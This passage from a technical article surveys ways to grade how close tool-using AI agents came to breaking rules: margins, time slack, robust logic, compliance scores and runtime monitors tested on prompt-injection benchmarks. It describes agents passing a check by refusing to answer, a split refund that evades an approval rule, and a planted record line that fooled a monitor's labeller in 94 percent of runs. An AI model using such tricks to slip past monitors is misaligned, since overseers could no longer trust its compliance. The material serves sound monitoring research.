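| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 0.309 | 0.067 | −0.0007 |

The first three rows are in requests. The last row uses signals rescaled from a range of 0 to 120 requests.

**Averages.** *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Discrete Average Space Robustness* (Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2016) replaces the minimum in "always" with the average over all steps. A run then scores higher for staying far from the limit most of the time, and the brief peak and the long stay get different scores. But the average is not sound, because the run that broke the rule scores 36.6 while the run that stayed at 52 and kept the rule scores only 8. The paper accepts this because it uses the average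 to plan a robot's movements, which makes the optimisation much faster, and adds separate constraints to ensure the robot keeps the rule. A monitor reading a finished trajectory has no such constraints.

An average can still be useful alongside the verdict if time spent near the limit is itself harmful, as it might be for a heavily loaded server. But an average works badly for running totals. In the refund run, the average room under rule A is $730. If the agent had made both refunds at the last step, the average would have been $1,838, even though the company would have paid out the same amount and ended just as close to the cap.

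**Smooth approximations.** The gradient of the minimum can change abruptly when a different step becomes the worst one, which is a problem for gradient-based optimisation. A common replacement for the minimum of a₁ to aₘ is −(1/k) ln(e^(−ka₁) + … + e^(−kaₘ)), where a larger k brings the result closer to the true minimum. For the maximum, the formula is (1/k) ln(e^(ka₁) + … + e^(kaₘ)). *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin, 2020) notes that the second formula overestimates the maximum and so loses soundness, meaning that a positive margin no longer guarantees the rule was met. For example, if a signal falls short of its target by 1 at all 12 steps, the true margin for "eventually" is −1, but the smooth version with k = 1 gives about +1.5.

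Gilpin and colleagues keep the smooth minimum but replace the smooth maximum with a weighted average that gives the largest values the most weight and never exceeds the true maximum, so a positive score always means the run kept the rule. A run can still score negative without breaking the rule, because the smooth minimum can fall below the true one by up to ln(m)/k. With k = 0.1, for example, the run that stayed at 52 scores −16.8, although it never broke the rule.

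The smooth minimum gives the long stay a lower score than the brief peak, which is the order we might want, but the size of the difference depends on k. The right k also depends on the units of the signal, so the scaling problem returns. Smooth versions are useful when a planner needs gradients to adjust a path. Someone who only wants to measure near misses in recorded trajectories has little reason to prefer them to the exact minimum.

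**Cumulative scores.** *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (Haghighi, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2019) adds up the margins at all the steps that satisfy an "eventually" or "until" condition. In its example, a signal has to enter the range from 1 to 3 within 10 steps. Two signals both have an ordinary margin of 1, but the one that arrives sooner and stays longer has a cumulative score of 7.5, compared with 2.5 for the other. In path planning for two simulated vehicles, maximising the cumulative score brought the vehicles to their destinations faster and kept them there longer than maximising the ordinary margin.

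The method computes separate positive and negative scores, because good and bad steps would cancel out in a single sum. The positive score is above zero exactly when the ordinary margin is, so it identifies kept rules reliably. But it is zero for every broken rule, so it cannot distinguish a slight breach from a large one. Haghighi and colleagues give no soundness theorem for the negative score. The cumulative score is most useful for goals that an agent should reach early and maintain, such as bringing a backlog of requests below a target. It was not designed to measure how long an agent stayed near a limit that it must never cross, and rules A and B need that measurement.

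**Arithmetic-geometric means.** Mehdipour and colleagues use different averages depending on whether the rule was kept. If every step satisfies an "always" rule, they add 1 to each rescaled margin, take the geometric mean (the product of the n values, raised to the power 1/n) and subtract 1. If any step fails, they set the positive margins to zero and take the ordinary average over all steps. They treat "and" the same way, but average over the parts of the rule instead of the steps. When an "eventually" or "or" rule is kept, they use the ordinary average of the positive margins instead of the maximum.

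This version is sound in both directions, because good steps can no longer cancel out bad ones. Runs that stay far from the limit throughout score higher. But the score is no longer a safe distance. In the brief-peak run it is 0.309, equivalent to 37 requests, although 9 more requests in the busiest minute would have broken the rule. Gilpin and colleagues describe the arithmetic-geometric mean as an underestimate of the ordinary margin. With both on the same scale, that is true for a kept "eventually" rule but not for a kept "always" rule, where the ordinary margin is the minimum and a mean is never below it.

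Mehdipour and colleagues chose the geometric mean for "always" so that a single step near violation would significantly affect the score, but with these numbers the effect is small. The brief-peak run scores 0.309, and an ordinary average of the rescaled margins would give 0.311. If the peak had been 59 requests instead of 52, the score would still have been 0.303. At 60 requests it drops to 0, and at 61 to −0.0007. The score therefore barely falls as the peak approaches the limit, which is where a near-miss measure needs to be most sensitive.

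Averaging the margins of rules joined by "and" causes a similar problem. With ranges of $4,000 and 120 requests, rules A and B have rescaled margins of 0.015 and 0.067 in the refund run, and the combined score is about 0.04. Adding a third rule that the agent kept easily, with a margin of 0.5, would raise the combined score to about 0.18, although the agent would be just as close to the refund cap. The arithmetic-geometric mean is therefore better for comparing how comfortably the agent kept the same rules in different runs than for finding runs in which it nearly broke one.

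A simpler way to recover what the minimum discards is to report the minimum with a count of the steps at which the margin was small. If "small" means 10 requests or fewer, both runs have a minimum of 8, but the brief-peak run has one small-margin step and the long stay has twelve. The minimum's guarantee still holds, and the count measures how long the agent was near the limit. Choosing the cutoff takes judgement, but anyone counting near misses by margin has to choose one.

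### The cost of computing a margin

For a finished trajectory, a monitor can work through the formula from the inside out, storing one margin per step for each part. "Always" and "eventually" each need a single pass from the last step back to the first, keeping the smallest margin so far for "always" and the largest for "eventually". "p until q" also needs only one backward pass. At each step, the monitor takes the smaller of p's current margin and the "until" margin already computed for the next step. The "until" margin for the current step is the larger of that result and q's current margin.

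A rule with a deadline requires finding the maximum over a separate window at each step. Donzé and colleagues avoid searching every window from scratch. As the window moves, their algorithm keeps a list of only the values that could still become the maximum. When a new value arrives, the algorithm discards any earlier value that is no larger, since the earlier one will leave the window first. Each value enters and leaves the list at most once, so the total work grows in proportion to the length of the trajectory and does not depend on the length of the deadline.

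When signals are continuous lines between recorded points, the amount of computation can grow exponentially with the depth of the formula. Combining two such lines can create new points where they cross, and each further layer of the formula can multiply these points. In tests with random signals and formulas up to 20 layers deep, the number of points grew by a factor of about 1.12 per layer on average and at most about 1.7. This growth does not occur with agent trajectories, because every part of the formula has exactly one value per step. The amount of computation is then proportional to the number of steps times the number of parts in the formula.

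The computation is fast in practice. For a signal with 100,000 points, Donzé and colleagues' program took about 0.02 seconds for "eventually" with a time window and 0.23 seconds for "until". An earlier tool took 17 to 27 seconds for "eventually" and about 8 minutes for "until". *RTAMT* (Ničković and Yamaguchi, 2020) presents a free library that computes margins for both recorded data and running systems. Most agent trajectories are far shorter than 100,000 steps, so computing their margins should take very little time. If the labeller calls a language model to turn each step into signals, those calls will probably account for nearly all of the time and money spent.

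## Scoring rules about events that either happen or do not

Most rules for agents concern tool calls that either happen or do not, such as rule C (log each refund within 5 steps) and rule D (read each order before refunding it). These rules have no signal to compare with a limit. Giving each atomic proposition the value +1 at steps where it is true and −1 where it is false produces a margin that only repeats the verdict, because minimums and maximums of +1 and −1 are always +1 or −1.

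In the refund run, the agent logged the $900 refund one step after paying it and the $1,040 refund four steps after. The maximum over each five-step window is +1, so rule C has a margin of +1, the same as if the agent had logged both refunds immediately. Rule D gets −1 because both of its parts get −1. "No refund until read" fails because the agent never read order 2, and "never refund order 2" fails because of the refund at step 7.

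The workaround can also hide information when a rule mixes events with quantities. For example, consider the constructed rule "whenever the agent issues a refund, total refunds are at most $2,000". Its margin at each step is the larger of −refund and 2,000 − total. If a refund brings the total to $2,500, the margin is the larger of −1 and −500, which is −1, so the size of the $500 breach is lost. Giving events the values +∞ and −∞ fixes this, because the margin is then −500. It does not help with rules that contain only events, which need another source of gradation.

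### Time slack

A monitor can grade a rule with a deadline by counting how many steps early or late the agent acts. The agent had until step 8 to log the first refund and did so at step 4, with 4 steps to spare. It had until step 12 to log the second and did so at step 11, with 1 step to spare. The smaller number, 1, is the time slack of rule C for the run. If the agent had logged the second refund at step 14, the slack would have been −2.

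Donzé and Maler introduced a general version of this measure, called time robustness. Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues (2023) define it in *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* as a slack counted in steps. The slack of an atomic proposition at a given step is the number of steps one can move away from that step before the proposition changes its truth value. It is positive if the proposition is true and negative if it is false. The slack of a whole formula is computed with the same minimums and maximums as for quantities. They prove that the verdict stays the same if each proposition shifts in time by no more than the size of this slack.

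This definition does not work directly on tool calls. A call is true at one step and false at the steps next to it, so its slack is 0 and rule C scores 0 on the refund run. The labeller can fix this by recording a state, "this refund has been logged", that stays true after the log entry. The definition then returns the expected 4 and 1, provided that only delays count and the time before the run counts as free of refunds. Each refund needs its own state, because otherwise a second refund on the same order would count as logged as soon as the agent paid it.

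The slack is smaller if events can move either earlier or later. For the first refund it falls from 4 to 2. For the second it falls from 1 to 0, because paying one step earlier and logging one step later would put the two events six steps apart. The choice of direction also matters in robotics. When Rodionova and colleagues planned a path to tolerate only early arrival, it could run 10 steps early but had no guaranteed tolerance for delay. Planning for both gave a tolerance of 4 steps either way.

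The score also depends on whether events are shifted together or separately. *Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals* (Lindemann, Rodionova and Pappas, 2022) gives an example in which two signals must stay close to each other during a time window. The rule still holds after a shift of 12 time units if both signals move together, but only 3 if they move separately. For rule C, only separate shifts are informative, because moving the refund and its log entry together never changes the gap between them. Separate shifts take more computation, since the number of shifted copies to check grows exponentially with the number of signals. For one refund and one log entry, each shifted by up to 5 steps either way, there are at most 121 copies to check.

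Time slack works equally well with clock time. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a rule that an agent may export data only if it received consent within the previous 24 hours. In the example log, consent arrives at hours 0 and 50, and exports happen at hours 12, 48 and 60. The monitor raises an alarm only at hour 48. The slack would be 12, −24 and 14 hours for the three exports, which also shows that consent had expired 24 hours before the export at hour 48.

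Time slack is less meaningful for ordering rules. The agent read order 1 two steps before refunding it, but reading it ten steps before would not have been safer, and the information might have been out of date by the time of the refund. The agent never read order 2, so no shift in time can repair the run, and the slack is minus infinity.

### Truth values between 0 and 1

The labeller can also give partial credit. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) uses LTLf[F], a quantitative temporal logic on finite traces in which every atomic proposition has a value from 0 to 1 at each step. If p has the value v, "not p" has the value 1 − v. The other operators use the same minimums and maximums as the margin for quantities. The paper uses the logic to produce training rewards, and its monitor stores running minimums and maximums to update the score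 at every step.

If every proposition has a value of exactly 0 or 1, the refund run scores 1 on rule C and 0 on rule D, the same as the verdicts. Suppose instead that a search at step 5 had displayed two of the five fields on order 2's page, and the labeller had given "the agent has read order 2" a value of 0.4. Rule D would then score 0.4.

The labeller supplies all the new information in this score. If we replace every value v with 2v − 1, "not" becomes a change of sign and the minimums and maximums work as before. LTLf[F] is therefore the recursion for quantities on a scale from −1 to 1, where the border between kept and broken moves from 0.5 to 0. Whether 0.4 is a sensible value for seeing two of the five fields depends on which two the agent saw. If one of the three it missed shows that the customer has already received a refund, seeing those two is not much better than seeing none.

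A model labeller's confidence is a poor choice of truth value. If the model is 60 percent sure that a message counts as a customer's consent, the 0.6 measures its certainty about what happened, not how close the agent came to getting consent. The minimum also combines probabilities incorrectly. If two independent events each have probability 0.6, they both happen with probability 0.36, but the minimum is 0.6.

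Adalat and Belardinelli's monitor grades broken rules less finely than kept ones. Once a run breaks a safety rule, meaning one that only forbids something, the monitor returns a fixed value of zero or less for the rest of the run. This makes sense for a reward, since an agent should not be able to earn back what it lost by running a red light. But the fixed value does not distinguish a small breach from a large one.

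### The weighted share of rules kept

A score can also be graded across rules while each rule remains pass or fail. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, do this for agents that call tools. Their compliance score is

C = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all the rules).

The same refund run gets different scores depending on how we weight and divide the rules. If rules A to D have equal weights, the run scores 0.75. If rule D has three times the weight of each of the others, it scores 0.5. If we split rules C and D into one rule per order, with equal weights, the agent kept five rules out of six and the run scores 0.83.

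Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that the score depends strongly on the weights. With equal weights, one arithmetic mistake can cause every later check that depends on the result to fail. They therefore sort the rules into six layers: which tools the agent chose, arguments copied from the prompt, the overall order of calls, the order within pairs of calls, the number of calls, and exact arguments including computed values. In their benchmark, a program generates the rules for each task from a correct trace. The layers for order and number of calls have about 73 percent of the weight, and the exact-argument layer has reduced weight.

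The layers still overlap, because a call in the wrong place usually breaks both the overall order and the order of a pair. Pair-order rules accounted for 55 to 77 percent of the weight that the tested models lost. A model can also get a high score while consistently failing one kind of check. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a compliance score of 0.735, but it passed only 15 percent of the checks on overall order, compared with about 95 percent or more in the four layers unrelated to order.

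The compliance score cannot detect near misses within a rule, because every run that keeps all the rules scores 1. It also gives different breaches the same score if their weights are equal. A run that logs a refund one step late would score 0.75, the same as the run that paid $1,040 on an unread order.

A rule can also count as satisfied because the situation it governs never arose. In a test with questions about code, Elkoussy and Perez required every name, file path and number in an answer to have appeared in a tool's output. An agent that refused to answer passed because its refusal contained nothing to check. When they told the models to answer only from retrieved evidence, most of the larger models' improvement came from refusals.

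### Edit distance to the other verdict

We can score a trajectory against a single rule by counting the fewest steps that one must insert, delete or replace to reverse the verdict. This count is the edit distance to the nearest trajectory with the opposite verdict. The score is positive if the trajectory followed the rule and negative if it broke the rule.

The refund run scores −1 on rule D because inserting a read of order 2 before step 7 would repair it. An agent that refunded three unread orders would score −3. This grading is useful because it counts the missing checks.

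The score is much less useful for runs that keep rule D, because they all score exactly +1, however careful the agent was. If an agent reads an order once and then refunds it, deleting the read breaks the rule, so the score is +1. Reading the order twice would raise the score if deletions were the only edits, but inserting one refund on another, unread order also breaks the rule.

Rule C has the same problem. Deleting either log entry breaks the rule, so both refunds are one edit away from a breach, although one had 4 steps to spare and the other had 1. If the only edit we allow is inserting filler steps, the distances become 5 and 2, but each is just the time slack plus one.

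*An Algebraic Framework for Runtime Verification* (Jakšić, Bartocci and colleagues, 2018) shows how to compute such distances. It translates the rule into an automaton, a diagram of states and permitted transitions. Each transition gets a weight that reflects how far the observed step is from what the transition requires. The weights along a path are combined into a single value, and the distance is the lowest value of any path through the automaton. Adding the weights counts every change, while taking the largest weight gives a worst-step distance like the margin for quantities.

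Jakšić and colleagues define a distance that does not depend on how someone writes the formula. In the earlier example, the signal at 0 had a margin of 1 or 2 depending on the formula, but its distance is 2 with either one. Their method treats traces of different lengths as infinitely far apart, so it replaces steps but never inserts or deletes them. Someone applying it to agents would probably want to add insertions and deletions, because skipping a check usually changes the length of the run.

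Edit distance to a single correct trajectory is easier to compute, but it does not measure whether the agent kept the rules. Elkoussy and Perez use it as one part of a training reward. Wrong arguments add 0.5 to the distance, while a wrong tool, an extra call or a missing call adds 1, and a total distance of d gives a reward of e^(−d). One harmless extra search therefore reduces this part of the reward from 1 to 0.37, even if the agent kept every rule.

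### One lapse or constant lapses

Robust linear temporal logic grades a rule by how persistently a run breaks it. Tabuada and Neider introduced it, and Mascle, Neider and colleagues (2018), in *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, adapted it for monitors. It replaces true and false with five truth values, each written as four bits. For the rule "always p" on an infinite run, they mean:

| Value | When p holds |
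|---|---|
| 1111 | At every step |
| 0111 | At all but finitely many steps |
| 0011 | Infinitely often, but it also fails infinitely often |
| 0001 | At least once, but only finitely often |
| 0000 | Never |

"And" takes the lower of two values and "or" takes the higher. If the agent in the refund run continued forever and never refunded order 2 again, rule D would get 0111, the mildest kind of violation. That value comes from the second half of the rule, "never refund order 2", which fails at only one step.

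These bits are hard to apply to agent runs because the runs end. Mascle and colleagues let the monitor report each bit as 0, 1 or undecided. After a prefix in which p failed at one step and held at the rest, the first bit is 0 and the last is 1, but the middle two are undecided because they depend on what happens later. A prefix in which p failed at every second step gives the same result. The monitor can therefore distinguish a rule that has sometimes held from one that has never held, but not one lapse from frequent lapses. Waiting for the end of the run does not help much, because on a finite run both middle conditions mean only that p holds at the last step. For a finished run, counting lapses and dividing by the number of opportunities is simpler and more informative.

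Robust logic is more useful for rules with an assumption, such as "if the order database always responds, the agent always reads before refunding". In ordinary logic, a single timeout makes the assumption false, so the agent satisfies the rule no matter what it does for the rest of the run. In robust logic, a small failure of the assumption excuses only an equally small failure by the agent. If the agent does worse, the rule gets the value of the agent's behaviour.

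Mascle and colleagues also show that robust logic makes more rules worth monitoring. For 44 percent of the formulas in an earlier set of experiments, a run can reach a point after which no finite continuation settles the ordinary verdict. None of the formulas has this problem under the robust version. This advantage matters less for agents, because the end of a session settles the verdict anyway.

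The way a rule is written can change its value here too. Suppose an agent deletes one customer record and never deletes another. "Always not delete" gets 0111, but "not eventually delete", which means the same in ordinary logic, gets 0000. In robust logic, "not" returns only 1111 or 0000, so it discards the degrees in between. *Omega-Regular Robustness* (2025) has the related aim of deriving an order of preference among runs from a plain temporal formula without any numbers attached.

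### Counting the steps to a verdict

Rules without a deadline have no time slack to measure. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) describes a monitor that estimates from the run itself how long an event should take. For each formula and step, the monitor computes the fewest further steps in which the formula could turn out true and the fewest in which it could turn out false. Either value can also be "infinite" or "impossible".

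The monitor uses these numbers to give one of five verdicts: true, presumably true, inconclusive, presumably false or false. If an event has not happened yet, the monitor compares the current wait with the longest successful wait earlier in the run. In one example, a system receives requests at steps 1, 4 and 7 and grants each of the first two after two steps. The run stops at step 7, before the system can grant the third. The verdict is "presumably true", because the system has always granted requests promptly. If the request from step 4 had instead still been waiting at step 7, the verdict would have been "presumably false".

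The method would give a warning during the refund run if it were applied to rule C without the deadline or the separation by order. The agent logged its first refund after one step. After step 8, the second refund can no longer be logged that quickly, so the verdict changes to "presumably false". It returns to "presumably true" when the agent logs the refund at step 11, three steps after an operator would have seen the warning.

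However, the standard depends on the agent's own history. After the second refund, a wait of four steps counts as normal, so an agent that gradually slows down may never trigger a warning. The numbers also provide little information about rules without a pending event. For rule D and order 2, they show that the breach came six steps after the start of the run, but not how serious it was.

Bartocci and colleagues found that equivalent formulas can get different verdicts. They tested three versions of a rule that one of two events, r or g, must keep happening:

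- G(F r ∨ F g)
- G F(r ∨ g)
- G F r ∨ G F g

The three versions mean the same on infinite runs. On one trace in which g happened at every second step, the first two versions evaluated to "presumably false" and the third to "presumably true". The third verdict matches common sense, since g was happening regularly. In the first version, the prediction for r outweighed the prediction for g. This disagreement is a reason to test a rule on sample runs before trusting its verdicts under counting semantics.

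### Distances between embeddings

Some rules concern what a message or tool result contains, which may be hard to express as a call or a number. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to an image or a text, so that similar items usually get similar lists. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) turns embeddings into atomic propositions for robots. An engineer supplies reference images of a situation, and the proposition is true if the robot's current camera image is within a threshold distance of the nearest reference. The threshold minus the actual distance is the margin, which the monitor combines using minimums and maximums as usual.

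In their example, a robot must not grasp an object, and the reference images show the object not grasped. The threshold is 0.409, and the distances over four steps are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The margin, which is the threshold minus the distance, falls from 0.082 to 0.035 to 0.006, and then to about −0.02 when the robot grasps the object.

The threshold determines where a near miss becomes a violation, so Kapoor and colleagues choose it from labelled runs. One method balances missed detections against false alarms. Another, conformal prediction, picks a threshold that has at least a chosen probability (90 percent in their tests) of detecting every true case in a new run. For a simulated car that had to reach a goal, switching to the conformal threshold raised the share of true cases detected from 83 to 93 percent but lowered the share of detections that were correct from 87 to 79 percent.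 The guarantee depends on new runs resembling the labelled ones, so it may no longer hold after someone retrains the agent.

The verdicts matched the true state at more than 96 percent of steps for the simulated car, and at 94 percent of steps on average in five recordings of real robots. The monitor got the order of the phases right in four of the five recordings and failed in one where different phases had similar embeddings. These tests checked only whether the margin had the right sign, not whether a smaller positive margin meant that the robot was closer to a violation.

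An agent's monitor could use text embeddings in the same way. Suppose the search result at step 5 of the refund run is 0.5 away from a typical order page and the threshold is 0.4. "The agent has read order 2" would then score −0.1, and so would rule D if its other events score +∞ and −∞. This would mean only that the search result's embedding was fairly close to that of an order page, not that the agent saw the facts it needed, nearly followed the rule, or probably issued a correct refund. Two refund calls that differ in one digit of the order number may have almost the same embedding, even if only one pays the right customer. Embedding distances therefore seem better suited to selecting messages for a person to review than to measuring how close an agent came to harm.

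### Choosing a score for each kind of rule

Rules about counts are the easiest to grade, because a count is already a signal. If an agent may issue at most three refunds per session, the refund run has a margin of one refund. Rates must be calculated first. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that a yes-or-no logic about past events can express "an alarm fires within k steps" but not a limit on the rate of false alarms over a moving window. If the labeller computes the rate at each step, the monitor can compare it with a limit as it would a count.

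Permission rules, which forbid an action outright, are the hardest to score. If an agent never deletes a record, we can't measure how close it came to deleting one, so attempts that a guard blocked are probably better evidence of a near miss than any score of the executed steps.

| Kind of rule | Example | Suitable score | What the score misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Log each refund within 5 steps | Time slack; counting semantics if there is no fixed deadline | Whether the log entry is correct |
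| Ordering | Read each order before refunding it | Pass or fail for each refund, and edit distance for broken runs | How close a compliant agent came to skipping the check |
| Count | Issue at most three refunds per session | Ordinary margin on the running count | The size of each refund |
| Permission | Never delete a customer record | Pass or fail, with separate counts of breaches and blocked attempts | How much harm each deletion would do |
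| Content | Never reveal another customer's address | Pass or fail from the labeller, with embedding distance to select messages for review | Small differences in wording that change the meaning |

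## Writing the rules and choosing what to record

Each of these scores depends on what the trajectory contains. A monitor cannot measure how close an approval came to expiring if nobody recorded when the supervisor gave it. Choosing the fields to record while writing the rules helps prevent such gaps.

### From a policy clause to a tested rule

The procedure has five steps. The example is an invented policy clause: "A refund above $500 needs a supervisor's approval from the past 24 hours."

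1. Start from a harm or a policy clause, and write down what goes wrong if the agent ignores it. Here, the company could lose money on a large refund that no supervisor had looked at.
2. Choose events and quantities that the trajectory can show. Nobody can observe whether the supervisor thought about the refund, but an entry in the approval system is observable. The agent's own message that it has approval should not count.
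3. Write the formula. Rules about earlier events are easier to write with a past operator, "once". O≤24h p holds at a step if p held at that step or at some point in the 24 hours before it. The clause becomes, for every order o and amount a, G(refund(o, a) ∧ a > 500 → O≤24h approved(o, a)).
4. Set the limits and scales. The clause supplies the $500 and the 24 hours, but someone still has to choose the units and decide how small a margin counts as near.
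5. Test the formula on runs that a person has already judged good, bad or borderline, and rewrite it where the verdicts disagree.

The last step reveals a gap in this formula. An agent that refunds $990 on one order in two payments of $495 never issues a refund above $500, so it satisfies the formula without any approval. Replacing the amount of each refund with the total paid so far on the order fixes this: G(refund(o) ∧ paid(o) > 500 → O≤24h approved(o, paid(o))).

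| Test run | Person's judgement | First formula | Revised formula | Revised margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $900 refund, approved 2 hours before | good | kept | kept | +∞ |
| $900 refund, no approval | bad | broken | broken | −$400 |
| Two $495 refunds on one order, no approval | bad | kept | broken | −$490 |
| $900 refund, approved 23.5 hours before | borderline | kept | kept | +∞ |
| $495 refund, no approval | borderline | kept | kept | $5 |
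| No refund | good | kept | kept | +∞ |

Refunds and approvals are events with values of +∞ or −∞ here, so only the dollar amount can produce a finite margin. The margin therefore doesn't show that one approval was half an hour from expiring, and measuring that requires a separate time slack. The run with no refund, in which the agent did nothing that the rule governs, also gets the same score as the run with a proper approval.

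Testing can show that a formula matches a clause, but not that the clause is good. Elkoussy and Perez note that a high compliance score does not make a harmful procedure safe. They also leave open how mistakes in the rules affect scores and training. Because their rules were program-generated, they did not have to write most of the formulas by hand, but a company with a written policy does.

### What is worth recording

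Seven kinds of information cover most rules for tool-using agents. Some give a real quantity, and others only show whether something happened.

| Subject of the rule | What to record | Quantity it can give | What remains an event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending and counts | Amount and object of each call, and the limit in force | Room left under the limit | Nothing |
| Deadlines | Times of the triggering event and the response | Time to spare | Whether the response was correct |
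| Approvals | Who approved what, for how much and when | Time until the approval expires | Whether anyone approved |
| Reads before writes | Object, time and returned fields of each read | Age of the information | Whether the agent read it at all |
| Scope of permissions | Permissions granted, and every object touched | Number of objects touched outside the scope | Whether one call was in scope |
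| Where data came from and went | Source of each value, and recipient of each message | Number of records sent out | Whether the recipient was a known one |
| Reversibility | State before and after each change, and how to undo it | Time left to undo the change | Whether anyone can undo it |

Some of these quantities measure the size of a breach but not how close an agent came to one. For example, the number of objects outside the scope distinguishes an agent that opened one forbidden file from an agent that opened fifty, but it is zero for every agent that stayed within its permissions, however close it came to exceeding them.

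Reversibility is often more useful as a condition inside a rule than as a score. A company might require approval only for irreversible changes, or set a wider margin for them. The labeller then has to identify those changes, and the tool's name may not be enough, because deleting a file, for example, is reversible if a backup exists.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* proposes twelve fields for every event: the time, the session, who acted, which tool they used, what it did, the object, the recipient, where the data came from, the ID of any approval, the state before the event, the state after it, and whether the content comes from a trusted system. The fields are meant for yes-or-no rules, but a graded monitor also needs amounts and the limits that applied at the time. None of the fields directly records reversibility, although the paper lists it as missing from current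 benchmarks.

### What missing fields cost

The same paper, from November 2026, measured what happens when a monitor lacks these fields. The researchers fed recorded trajectories from three benchmarks to MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal rules about data, and did not run any agents. AgentDojo contains attacks hidden in emails and other text that an agent reads. STAC contains attacks built from chains of calls that look harmless individually. R-Judge contains agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

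All five rules had the same form, requiring approval before a risky action. The risky actions were destroying data, switching off a protection, making a payment, sending data out, and changing a setting or device. For example, the rule for destructive actions was G(destructive(a) → O approved(a)). A labeller sorted tools into these groups based on words such as "delete" in their names.

| Recorded runs | Successful attacks or unsafe runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
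|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (GPT-4o) | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | The set has no harmless runs |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The researchers attribute the false alarms on AgentDojo to the records, not the logic. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval, so every payment broke the payment rule. A simple list of forbidden words would have given the same verdicts. In the banking tasks, where attackers and ordinary customers both move money, the rules flagged 97.4 percent of successful attacks and 79.2 percent of harmless runs. None of the three benchmarks records real timestamps, so the researchers could test rules with time limits only on logs they wrote themselves.

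Adding an approval field to AgentDojo would not help, because the user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so nobody can approve its actions. STAC has conversations, and a search of the users' messages found language that might grant permission in 70 of its 483 attacks, but that language came before the harmful step in only 3. Prior approval is much more common in τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks whose policy requires confirmation. In 1,039 of its 1,980 trajectories (52.5 percent), the user explicitly gave permission before the agent changed any data.

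The τ-bench figures leave some doubt about how much approvals would improve precision. Agents changed data in 88.7 percent of its trajectories, and the search found no prior permission in about 41 percent of those. A rule that required approval before every change would flag all of these runs. Some of the agents probably did skip the confirmation, but in other runs the search may have missed an unusual way of saying yes. τ-bench contains no attacks, so its figures do not measure how well the rule would separate attacks from ordinary work. Another reason for the low detection on R-Judge is that most of its unsafe runs involve harmful content, such as bad advice, which rules about the order of calls cannot detect however complete the record is.

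There is better evidence that extra information helps when the record contains it. The AgentDojo banking runs show which payees appeared earlier in the customer's account data, so the researchers wrote a rule that flags only payments to unknown payees. This rule reduced false alarms from 11 to 6 of 25 harmless runs compared with the general payment rule, but it also reduced detection of successful attacks from 79.2 to 70.0 percent. Across 700 harmless banking runs with many models, it removed 75 false alarms. It could not have added any, because it flags only some of the payments that the general rule flags. The paper's significance test is therefore not very informative, and it is more useful to compare the false alarms removed with the attacks missed.

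An attacker can also write to the record that the monitor reads. When the researchers planted one line formatted like an account entry, the attacker's payee became "known" in 94 percent of the 403 runs that the rule had flagged. They then changed the labeller to treat a payee as known only if it appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had made, and the planted line no longer worked in any run. On the original runs the two versions behaved identically, with the same detections and false alarms, so ordinary test runs would not have revealed the weakness. A test set should include runs in which someone has tampered with the text that the agent reads.

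### Letting models label and logic keep track of time

A keyword search can find a tool called "delete", but many rules refer to things that can only be recognised by reading the text, such as a warm greeting or a customer's consent. A language model can label these events for a monitor, or it can read the whole log and judge it directly. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) compares the two approaches.

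Their system, TRAC, uses a language model as the labeller. After each step, a program rewrites the formula into what the rest of the run must still satisfy. For example, "eventually pick up and later put down" becomes "eventually put down" once the agent has picked the object up. If the remaining formula becomes false, the agent has broken the rule. TRAC then resets the formula so that it can catch further violations. (The same paper also uses TRAC to predict and prevent violations during a run.)

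The researchers audited logs from language model agents in three simulated environments: a truck delivery problem, a cooking game called TextWorld, and a set of elementary science tasks called ScienceWorld. The rules included "package 2 should be delivered before package 1" and "if you take an item, you have to examine it in the next step". They compared four methods over 40 runs:

- a language model judging the log from the rules in English;
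- the same, with examples of compliance and violation for each rule;
- the same, with examples and a correct list of what was true at each step;
- TRAC with a language model as the labeller.

The measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of reported violations that were real with the share of real violations that the method found. TRAC had the highest F1 scores in all three environments, and small models labelling for TRAC matched or beat the largest models working as judges. Giving the judges correct labels did not reliably improve their scores, which suggests that they had trouble following the order of events rather than recognising them.

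The comparison favours TRAC in one respect, because the researchers defined the right answers by running TRAC with perfect labels. TRAC could therefore lose points only through labelling errors. A judge could also lose points by interpreting the English rule differently from the formula, or by not handling the steps after a violation as TRAC does.

A separate experiment avoids much of this problem. The researchers generated random sequences of observations and asked models, without tools, whether event A occurred and event B followed later. Smaller models began to fail when the gap reached about 10 steps, and their accuracy fell almost to chance. The strongest models stayed accurate on this rule at gaps of up to 1,000 steps, but their accuracy also dropped when a rule allowed 16 different orders of events. More recent models may do better, but a monitor with correct labels makes no mistakes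 of this kind at any length.

The six labelling models were right 98 to 99 percent of the time in ScienceWorld and 87 to 99 percent in TextWorld, but only 77 to 79 percent in the truck problem, where a 7-billion-parameter model did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since models of such different sizes were about equally accurate there, the propositions or the labelling instructions are a more likely cause of the mistakes than the models. Rewriting an unclear proposition may help more than using a larger labeller.

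### How a labelling error changes the margin

Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC never reports a false violation if its labels are perfect. When labels are imperfect, the effect of an error depends on whether it is in a quantity or an event.

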